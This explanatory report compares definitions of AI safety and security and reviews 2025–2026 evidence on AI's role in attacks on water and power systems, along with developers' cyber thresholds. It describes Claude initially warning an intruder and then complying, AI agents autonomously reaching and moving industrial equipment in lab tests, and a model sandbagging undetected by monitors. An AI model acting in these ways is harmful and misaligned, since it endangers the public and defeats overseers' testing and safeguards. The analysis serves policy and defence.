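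Under the most inclusive version of the test, only the severity of the harm AI could cause matters, whatever its source. A hacker, a malfunction or an AI system with its own goals could each cause a catastrophe. Stricter versions include only harm from future systems, or only harm from systems that act on their own. The argument for focusing on severity is that some of these harms may be irreversible, so people could not learn from the first disaster and do better next time.

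Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the definition would arbitrarily exclude much of safety researchers' work. Most safety experiments use existing models, and methods for making those models resist manipulation have no special connection with catastrophe. Such work would count as AI safety only with a further argument that its findings will apply to future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation.

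The test is also hard to apply to infrastructure attacks in advance. A script that stops one town's pumps for a day may do little lasting harm, but many people could die if attackers used it against thousands of systems at once. A developer deciding whether its model should write such scripts cannot know which will happen. Research on AI-enabled hacking in general could therefore count as AI safety under this definition, while preventing a typical attack on a small utility would not.

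### Malicious use and malfunctions together

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security as the system's resilience to "technical interference", such as a cyberattack on it or a leak of its source code. Under these definitions, using a model to attack a power company is a matter of safety rather than security.

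The assessment divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, scams, manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs. Bengio and colleagues expect that efforts to prevent harm will sometimes fail, so they also discuss making society more resilient, including by strengthening critical infrastructure. Their account of managing AI risks therefore includes work done at facilities such as water plants.

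This usage is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, but it describes a property of an AI system, while theirs describes a field of research. The assessment also covers less than its definition of safety allows. The 2026 edition is limited to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and to "emerging risks" at the frontier of their abilities. Partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader subject, it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. A biased model can still be unsafe under the assessment's definition.

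Lin and colleagues criticise the 2025 edition for extending "safety" to malicious use, because the word then covers both accidents and attacks, which need different treatment. The 2026 edition largely avoids this problem by discussing malicious use and malfunctions separately. Treating safety as a property of the AI system is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that can find flaws in software may help an attacker exploit them or help a defender repair them first. A copy of the model held by a hostile intelligence service would be more likely to cause harm than an identical copy held by a utility's security contractor. Testing the model alone can therefore measure what it is able to do, but not how safe it is if safety includes malicious use.

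### The four cases compared

The table shows whether each definition makes a case an AI safety problem.

| Case | Intent | What needs protecting | All harm from AI | Catastrophe | Malicious use or malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers use a model to write an attack script for water controllers | No | Yes, and sometimes AI security too | Yes | If severe enough | Yes, as malicious use |
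| An AI agent breaks into a system on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | If severe enough | Yes, as a malfunction |
| An AI controller mismanages a grid, with no attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | If severe enough | Yes, as a malfunction |
| Hackers use default passwords, without AI | No | No | No | No | No |

The definitions disagree outright only about the state hackers. Lin and colleagues exclude their attack from AI safety because the harm is intentional. The other definitions include it, though the catastrophe test does so only if the harm is severe enough. Disputes about whether AI-enabled attacks belong to AI safety are therefore mostly about whether a human attacker's intent should exclude a harm from the field. The attack also involves AI security, meaning the protection of the AI system itself, if the hackers had to get past the model's safeguards.

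The AI agent passes the intent test, even though it could have planned the break-in step by step, because Lin and colleagues assign misaligned goals to safety and no person wanted this harm. For the owner of the invaded computers, the break-in is still a security breach. Under Bengio and colleagues' definitions, it is a malfunction because the agent did not operate as its developer or user intended. They would call it loss of control only if there were no clear way to regain control, so an agent that its developer can switch off would not qualify.

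The grid controller is the clearest example of an accident. It is in the last column because of the definition's wording. The 2026 assessment itself covers general-purpose AI, which excludes software built only to balance a grid. A blackout that lasted weeks across a country might be large enough to meet the catastrophe test, but a blackout in one suburb would be too small.

All the definitions exclude the hackers who use default passwords without AI, even though they could do as much damage as the hackers who use a model. Under the catastrophe test, AI must have played some part in the harm, but the cause doesn't otherwise matter. Without that condition, a severe flood would be an AI safety problem. Changing the passwords might stop both groups, whichever definition applies.

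### The precedent of industrial safety and security

Industrial engineers had to deal with the ambiguity of "safety" and "security" long before AI companies did. Safety engineers in a chemical plant worked to prevent explosions and leaks, and they mostly assumed that equipment failed by chance. Keeping out intruders was a separate discipline with its own rules. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) called the ambiguity of the two words "very problematic" for protecting critical infrastructure, where people from many disciplines have to work together. Other terms were ambiguous too. The book chapter *Integrity* says that safety engineers use "integrity" for how reliably a protective device works, while in security it means that nobody has altered the system improperly.

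A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed why the separation was dangerous. The attackers, whose malicious software was later named Triton, had reached the plant's emergency shutdown equipment. The equipment detected a fault and stopped the plant, and nobody was hurt. If the attackers had disabled it unnoticed, they could then have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas with nothing to prevent it. Calculations of how often such equipment fails by chance are little help in estimating the risk from an intruder who can make it fail on purpose.

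Standards had begun to connect safety and security before Triton. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic equipment that must work for a plant to stay safe, and rates it on four levels. A device that acts only in an emergency must fail, on average, less than once in every 10 times it is needed at the lowest level, and less than once in every 10,000 at the highest. The 2010 edition told engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they identify hazards. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the threat, with reference to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. IEC 62443 also has four levels, but bases them on the attacker the equipment must withstand, from someone who causes a breach casually or by accident to a well-funded group with specialist skills.

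The two standards connect the disciplines without merging them. Safety engineers identify what must not fail, security engineers protect it from attackers, and each group keeps its own measurements. A single scale would be hard to justify. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that safety's usual definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, does not suit security because probability is the wrong concept there. Law and regulation can also keep the disciplines separate. Menon and Vidalis, of the University of Hertfordshire, note that British safety rules require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, while cybersecurity is regulated very differently.

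The precedent applies best to AI when someone attacks a model's safeguards. The Triton attackers targeted equipment meant to prevent an accident, and a user who tricks a model into answering a dangerous request bypasses training meant to prevent harmful answers. In both cases, security specialists have to defend a protection that safety specialists designed. The standards are also encouraging because they divided the work without requiring engineers to agree on a single definition of safety.

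The precedent is less useful when hackers use a model to attack a water plant. The owner of a chemical plant is responsible for both the dangerous process and the equipment that protects it, and can make the two teams work together. An AI developer and a water utility may have no contract, so an engineer who identifies AI-written scripts as a hazard at the plant cannot require the developer to act. The precedent is even harder to apply to an AI agent that attacks on its own, because the agent is both the faulty equipment and the intruder. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that harms from autonomous AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

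According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025), safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment, but governments and researchers increasingly consider this too narrow for AI. Attacks on power or water can cause physical harm, so how broadly harm is defined matters less for them than for bias.

### One word in Chinese

Chinese (*anquan*), Russian (*bezopasnost*) and German (*Sicherheit*) each use one word for both safety and security. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and a Chinese reader could easily see the same phrase in both names.

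Qi and colleagues describe how the distinction between safety and security complicated cooperation on nuclear weapons. American officials treated nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, separately from nuclear security, which deals with malicious people. They could often share safety techniques with other countries, but sharing security techniques might have exposed weaknesses in America's own systems, so they had to be precise about which they meant, especially in translation. Qi and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings over AI. For example, the United States might propose an "AI safety" agreement that covered attackers, surprising countries that had kept the two subjects separate in other fields. Negotiators who want an agreement to cover attacks on power grids would do better to mention those attacks explicitly than to rely on the word "safety" or "security".

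### What a definition can settle

A definition of safety has practical effects when an institution uses it to decide what to fund or regulate. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". A team that wanted to protect a grid's AI controller from hackers would have needed other funding, perhaps from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which was funding such defences. American rules on medical devices had a similar omission. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

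A definition of AI safety can't be used to measure how much AI contributed to an attack. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. The model added little risk if the state hackers could have written their script in an afternoon without help, and a great deal if they could never have written it themselves. Either way, the attack is a safety matter under the assessment's definition and falls outside AI safety under the intent test. A definition also can't determine which measures would prevent the most attacks, or which agency should have the power to require them.

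## What AI adds to an attack on infrastructure

The risk an AI model adds to an attack depends on which parts of the attack were hard without AI. Hackers sabotaged industrial equipment years before language models could write working programs.

An attack that does physical damage usually has five stages. The attackers find a target, get into its computers, cross from the office network to the operational technology (OT), learn how the physical process behaves, and then make the equipment do something harmful. They can skip the third stage if the operator has connected a controller directly to the internet. By late 2026, investigators had documented attackers using AI in the first three stages. Most of the evidence on AI's use in the last two comes from laboratories.

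### Finding a target

Attackers do not need AI to find exposed equipment. Commercial services scan the internet and list the devices that respond, and simple scripts can then query those devices by the thousand. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from controllers, sent to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. Attempts to change something on a controller were much rarer, and all came from one machine.

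It is harder to tell which of these devices matter, because an address alone does not show whether a controller runs a town's pumps or a car wash. AI can help by sorting through large amounts of material. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that AI agents can already scout a network and analyse what they find without necessarily setting off alarms. But AI cannot scan a controller that its owner has taken off the internet unless the attacker first gets into the controller's network.

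### Getting in

Attackers usually get in through a software flaw or a weak password. AI models have quickly become better at using software flaws. In 2025 the security company Forescout tested 50 models and found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In its next round of tests, all the 2026 models completed both research tasks and half produced a simple exploit on their own, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*.

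In the federal warning of August 19, 2026, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five agencies described hackers who used AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers from public information about the controllers and their known flaws. The hackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and used AI to revise them quickly. The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make working tools.

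The agencies reported no damage from the scripts. They thought the hackers were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They did not name a group or country, and in the technical part of the warning they did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts.

Water was one of the six sectors that the hackers targeted most, along with energy, chemicals, food and agriculture, critical manufacturing and commercial facilities. The agencies did not say that anyone had used the scripts in the July attacks on American water systems. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the type of device named in the warning had played a key role in those attacks. This makes a connection plausible, but different hackers often go after the same popular equipment.

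AI has not removed the ordinary obstacles at this stage. The scripts in the warning depended on known flaws, poor configuration and controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The agencies therefore gave conventional advice to install security updates, set passwords and disconnect the controllers from the internet.

Attackers are also using AI to break into office networks. *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (Industrial Cyber Brief, December 1, 2026) summarised a CISA guide to defending against software that uses AI to find flaws and breach networks at machine speed. Incidents had affected federal, state, local and tribal governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The newsletter placed the danger mainly in office networks and where they connect to operational technology (OT).

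AI also makes it harder to judge how dangerous attackers are from the quality of their attacks. Defenders have often assumed that hackers who are more technically sophisticated, or who use a wider range of techniques, are more dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified a year of attacks investigated by the AI company Anthropic, using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and found patterns that challenge this assumption. One likely reason is that a beginner with a capable model can now use techniques that once took years to learn.

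### Crossing from office systems to OT

The best-documented case of AI helping an attacker move toward operational technology (OT) took place in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government bodies. The victims included the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Another victim was the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

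Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February. They asked Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, to help analyse the intrusion at the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its account as *AI in the Breach*.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that passed data between the industrial systems and the office. Nobody had told the model anything about industrial systems, but it recognised the server as a route toward them and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems, and the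 attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, as SecurityWeek reported.

A person chose to break into the utility and directed the search of its network, but Claude picked out the link to the operational technology by itself. The common description of this case as AI targeting a water system unprompted is therefore only partly accurate. Accounts of the next step differ: Dragos describes the model as investigating ways in independently, while Help Net Security reports that the attacker told it to attack the server. Either way, a person directed the intrusion and the model made one important suggestion.

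That suggestion was important because the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states, "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." An ordinary data thief could have overlooked the same server without knowing what it was. Dragos concludes that AI has made OT more visible to the many criminals who break into office networks for other reasons.

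AI also made the attack faster. Claude identified the link to the OT within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network, which Dragos expects would take a person considerably longer. It wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 parts for exploring and exploiting the network, and kept repairing it as parts failed. Another tool, for controlling hacked computers remotely, went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

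None of these techniques was new, since the program drew on publicly available methods. Dragos did not think current models gave attackers any new ability against industrial systems, and a reasonably good password was enough to stop this attempt. Dragos also concluded that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities should monitor their OT networks. This is sensible advice, though Dragos sells monitoring products.

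The evidence for AI's role is unusually good because it comes from the attacker's own files. The attacker's identity is much less clear. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and Gambit's researchers told reporters they did not believe a foreign government was involved. Mexican authorities have denied the breach, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) classifies it as an incident in which harm occurred, based on Gambit's report and expert analysis. Claude at first warned the attacker about apparent malicious intent but later complied, which is a matter for the developer's safeguards.

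### Understanding the physical process

An attacker who reaches a controller can usually send it a command, but engineers learn which commands will do lasting damage only over years of working with a particular kind of plant. Help Net Security argues that physical damage from hacking has been rare mainly because attackers lack this knowledge. It illustrates the point with attacks from a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 industrial incidents in the second quarter of 2026.

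In one of them, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing its settings. Engineers took most of a week to rebuild the system. The intruder evidently understood refrigeration. In another, someone wrote malicious software to sabotage Israeli water treatment plants, but a mistake in the code that checked whether it had reached its target made it delete itself. Most of the code meant to interfere with the water was also missing. The developers had managed to write the code that spread the software between computers, which requires no knowledge of water treatment.

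Kaspersky's researchers thought many recent attempts to attack industrial systems looked "timid, lazy, or clumsy". By contrast, a sabotage program from 2005 quietly falsified the results of engineering simulations. Its developers knew enough about nuclear weapon design to falsify only the calculations that mattered. Very few attackers have ever had that kind of expertise.

AI could make some of the knowledge attackers need easier to get. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security firm, told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals closely before they could target it successfully. A specialist quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worried that anyone determined enough can now feed public technical drawings and process manuals into a model and learn how a plant's controls work.

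Help Net Security goes further and presents Monterrey as the point where the gap in knowledge starts to close, because the model recognised the industrial gateway and explained its significance. This seems premature, since Claude could recognise that a server led to a water system from general knowledge of industrial software. To work out how to damage the system, it would have needed to know about the tanks, pumps and safety devices, none of which it saw. The case is good evidence about crossing to the OT but provides almost no evidence about understanding the process behind it.

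Manuals explain how a type of equipment works, but the same equipment may be arranged quite differently from one plant to another, so attackers also study the target itself. According to the August warning, the hackers used their access to controllers to learn about the facilities they might later disrupt. An AI model could presumably shorten that study, but no public account of a real attack describes one doing so.

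### Causing damage

On September 1, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported tests in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities use. The next day, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) still described the situation as "not disastrous just yet".

Six weeks later, the consulting firm Booz Allen published tests in which AI agents carried out attacks themselves. The firm ran eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with industrial systems the agents had not seen before. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the agents met every objective, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial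 control network in just over 16 minutes.

This is the clearest evidence that current models can complete the later stages of an attack. An attacker who can move equipment may still fail to damage a working plant, because operators may notice odd behaviour and switch to manual control, and separate safety devices may stop the process. But real plants can also be easier to attack than a laboratory, because some of their older equipment has no passwords.

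No one has reported the use of AI in the attacks on record that had physical effects. The most serious American example is a campaign that US agencies attribute to an Iranian-affiliated group. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks since at least March on exposed controllers in water, energy and local government. The attackers altered what operators saw on their screens and disabled some alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone knowing. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. The agencies do not mention AI in their account of these methods.

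The July attacks on water systems reached 12 states, according to *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers* (Paganini, 2026), but their effects were modest. The boil-water notices were a precaution after hackers changed the water pressure in some towns. In its summary of the month, CISA said the attacks had not caused significant disruption, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026).

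A British power plant also shut down for four days that month, reportedly because of hackers linked to Iran. The Telegraph broke the story on August 22, and its report is the source of most of what is publicly known, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk. Its statement, which appears in The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026), did not blame Iran. Ynet reported that the authorities have declined to identify the plant.

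Attribution is less certain than the headlines suggest. Mueller had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, thought Iran was probably responsible, but he wrote that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics" and warned that another country could have staged the attacks to look Iranian. Nobody has reported that the attackers used AI, and the public does not know which devices they reached.

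### Tests of complete attacks

A model can be good at each stage of an attack and still fail to finish one, because errors accumulate. If an attack has *n* steps, and a model has a probability *p* of completing each of them, its chance of completing them all is

P = p<sup>n</sup>

A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each step would complete about 19% of its attempts at a 32-step attack, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would complete about 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a large difference to a long attack. This calculation assumes that the model has only one try at each step. A model that detects a failure and tries something else can do much better.

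At the start of 2026, models could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The agents in Booz Allen's laboratory adapted when something blocked them, which suggests that this limit had weakened considerably by October.

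In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured the trend with two simulated networks, one representing a company, which takes 32 steps to attack, and one representing an industrial control system, which takes seven. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each varying amounts of computing power to use during the attack.

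Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power. If *S* is the number of steps completed and *C* the amount of computing, then roughly

S = a + b log C

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model. Each doubling of the computing adds about the same number of steps. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model, but has to keep doubling the budget to make the same progress again. The institute saw no sign of a plateau.

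*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of anonymous research notes, reports that the best model on the company network, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 15.6 of the 32 steps, at about £65 per attempt. That is six times as many steps as the best model completed 18 months earlier. A human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack. These scores measure how well a model gets through an office network, which is only the first stage of an attack on a plant. Anthropic and others have released stronger models since February.

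In an earlier experiment, in the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, used Claude to re-create cyberattacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA. They wanted to help defenders, who can repeat an attack after each repair to see whether the repair works. The laboratory estimated that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

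The time saved was large, but the researchers had done part of the work in advance. They built the software that turned plain-language instructions into a series of actions, and gave Claude ready-made tools for some of the steps. They also chose which attacks to re-create. When one of the tools failed during a run, Claude switched to a different known technique. The model used, Claude Sonnet 4, was already out of date when Anthropic described the work.

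The largest set of tests comes from Frenos, a company that sells security products for industrial systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that the danger is growing. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular objectives. They ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete attack plan, an average of 252 per model. Sabin reported the results in October 2026:

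| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models in these tests had to write a plan but not carry it out. A sound plan can fail at the first unexpected obstacle. The attacker in Monterrey had a plausible route to the utility's OT but could not guess the password. The tests also left out much of the work of finding and exploring a network, because the models received information about their targets at the outset.

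But a skilled attacker may get better results from the same models than Frenos did, because Frenos used a simple setup to guide them. Harry Thomas, its chief technology officer, told Sabin that a more capable setup could have improved the models' results.

Frenos did not name the models, so the gaps between their results are hard to interpret. Some of the weaker frontier models may have lacked the knowledge to plan an attack, or they may have had it and refused. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because an attacker may find a way around a refusal. The foreign open-weight model's result is perhaps the most worrying, because it outperformed three of the frontier models and its developer cannot withdraw it from anyone who has downloaded it.

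The tests show fast progress at every stage. By October the best models could already plan attacks reliably, and in Booz Allen's laboratory they could also execute them reliably. Dragos wrote in May that it had not seen attackers using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Both findings can be right, because the laboratory tests measured what models can do, while Dragos was describing what attackers had done with them.

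### The argument that AI is incidental

Many security specialists think AI is a distraction from the real problem. Utilities have left controllers for pumps and other equipment exposed to the internet with weak passwords or none, and a hacker who finds one does not need an AI model to use it.

The incidents give this view a good deal of support. For each one, the table shows AI's known role and the physical effect.

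| Incident | Known role of AI | Physical effect | Who is blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, early 2026 | Wrote the tools, identified the link to the OT and tried passwords | None known | Unknown attacker |
| Scripts aimed at US controllers, August 2026 | Wrote and revised the scripts | None reported | Nobody named |
| Exposed US controllers, from March 2026 | None reported | Disruption at several organisations | Iranian-affiliated group, according to US agencies |
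| US water systems, July 2026 | None reported | Changes in water pressure and boil-water notices | Suspected Iranian groups |
| British generator, July 2026 | None reported | Four-day shutdown | Iran-linked hackers, according to the Telegraph |
| Israeli food producer, spring 2026 | None reported | Destroyed compressors | Iranian state-directed group, according to the company that investigated |

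AI clearly did part of the work in two of the incidents, and neither is reported to have caused physical damage. Four others had physical effects, but there are no reports that the attackers used AI. Hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 industrial devices in the United States in a similar campaign that began in November 2023, when AI models were far weaker.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because investigators seldom see how an attacker wrote a tool. They know about Claude's role in Monterrey because Gambit recovered the attacker's files, but most victims have only traces on their own machines. A script written by AI can look much like one written by a person. "None reported" may therefore mean either that the attackers did not use AI or that nobody could tell.

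Specialists who stress AI's importance accept much of the argument. Those who spoke to Sabin in August thought AI was not fundamentally changing how hackers break in. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security said it was making existing weaknesses quicker and cheaper to exploit, and reducing the skill required. But if they are right, AI and weak passwords both add to the number of successful attacks. That number is roughly the number of people able to attack, multiplied by how many targets each of them tries and how often an attempt succeeds. Weak passwords and exposed equipment raise the success rate, while AI mostly raises the number of attackers and the number of targets each one tries.

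Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups each try to break into ten utilities and succeed 5% of the time. That would result in 50 break-ins. If AI doubled the number of capable groups, there would be 100. If utilities then halved the success rate by taking controllers offline, the number would fall back to 50. The strong part of the argument is that better defences would work against every attacker, with or without AI. But the easier the targets are, the more harm each additional attacker can do, so it is more worrying that AI could increase the number of people trying when a weak password is enough to get in.

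AI also gives defenders less time to react. If an intruder has to work out what a utility's office network contains, the utility may notice the intrusion and still have days to keep the intruder out of the OT. In Monterrey the model identified the link to the OT within hours, and Booz Allen's agents took about 15 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its controls. A small utility with no one on duty at night may be unable to respond that quickly, even if its defences would delay a human attacker.

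### What would have differed without AI

Without AI, the attacker in Monterrey would probably still have broken into government networks, since the techniques were public, but the work would have taken longer and might have reached fewer victims. The attacker might never have tried to break into the operational technology (OT), because they do not seem to have known what the server was. The water supply would have been equally safe with or without AI, because the attacker did not get past the password. At a utility with a default password on the same server, AI might have made the outcome much worse.

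How much AI added to the August scripts depends on who wrote them. It may have saved an experienced state team some weeks, but a group with no background in industrial systems might not have been able to write them without it. The agencies did not identify the hackers, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of group it was.

The evidence so far does not show that AI changed the outcome of the July water attacks or the shutdown in Britain. The number of attacks has grown, but US agencies think Iranian-affiliated hackers increased their activity in response to the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Comparing the 75 devices of the earlier campaign with the 100 or so water systems targeted in July 2026 therefore cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of the war. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because one counts devices and the other counts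 systems.

Experiments can better separate AI's contribution from the attacker's own ability. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, examines "human uplift", meaning how much AI improves on what people can do by themselves. It recommends that governments require developers to report the potential uplift from their models, and that AI companies and security analysts build a shared database linking misuse of models to malicious activity online. Investigators who found a suspicious script at a water plant could then check whether someone had asked a model to write one like it.

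## What AI developers can do, and what AI safety laws ask of them

A developer can make a frontier model less useful to hackers in five steps. The developer tests how well the model attacks computers, compares the result with a threshold set in advance, adds safeguards, restricts access to the strongest version, and watches for misuse after release. Companies began doing this under policies they wrote themselves. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to assess and manage the worst risks, though their laws differ considerably in how they treat attacks on infrastructure.

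### Testing for attack capability

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack what, and with which skills and tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, says developers typically begin with the most severe outcomes. Its first example is a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Developers then choose measurable tasks that resemble parts of such an attack.

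*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its model Astra. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found ways into both. These tests all involved ordinary computers rather than the controllers in a water plant.

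Such tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since people may later find better ways to guide the model. A model might also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company instructed Astra to do badly on purpose, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

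### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can find and write working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human involvement. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also qualifies if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the goal. OpenAI gives "hacking military or industrial systems" as an example of the danger. "Critical systems" could well include infrastructure, but neither threshold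 mentions power or water.

Google DeepMind sets what it calls critical capability levels. In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the cyber level if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording does not mention infrastructure either. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another kind of level, called tracked capability levels, in some areas. The current edition of the framework still lists cyberattacks under misuse, separately from misalignment.

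The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California law. According to Anthropic's announcement, that framework sorts models into tiers of capability.

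OpenAI's thresholds suit a bank or a browser maker better than a small water utility. They measure how well a model can attack hardened targets, but the controllers that hackers reached in 2026 often had weak passwords or none. A model far below the Critical threshold could help with such an attack. The lowest of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's compliance framework includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". The AI-written scripts described in the federal warning of August 2026 seem to fit that tier, since they relied on known flaws.

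The scale of harm also matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if people could not have caused the same harm as easily with the tools of 2021. An attack that shuts down one town's pumps for a day would not count as severe, and an attacker could have carried it out in 2021 with a default password. However, the company says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

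### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

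The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its protections and then judged them sufficient. By then it was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's judgement may have been sound, but the company itself wrote the rule, tested the model and decided that it had complied.

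The other companies' policies have the same weakness. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit on its own to following the recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

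### Safeguards

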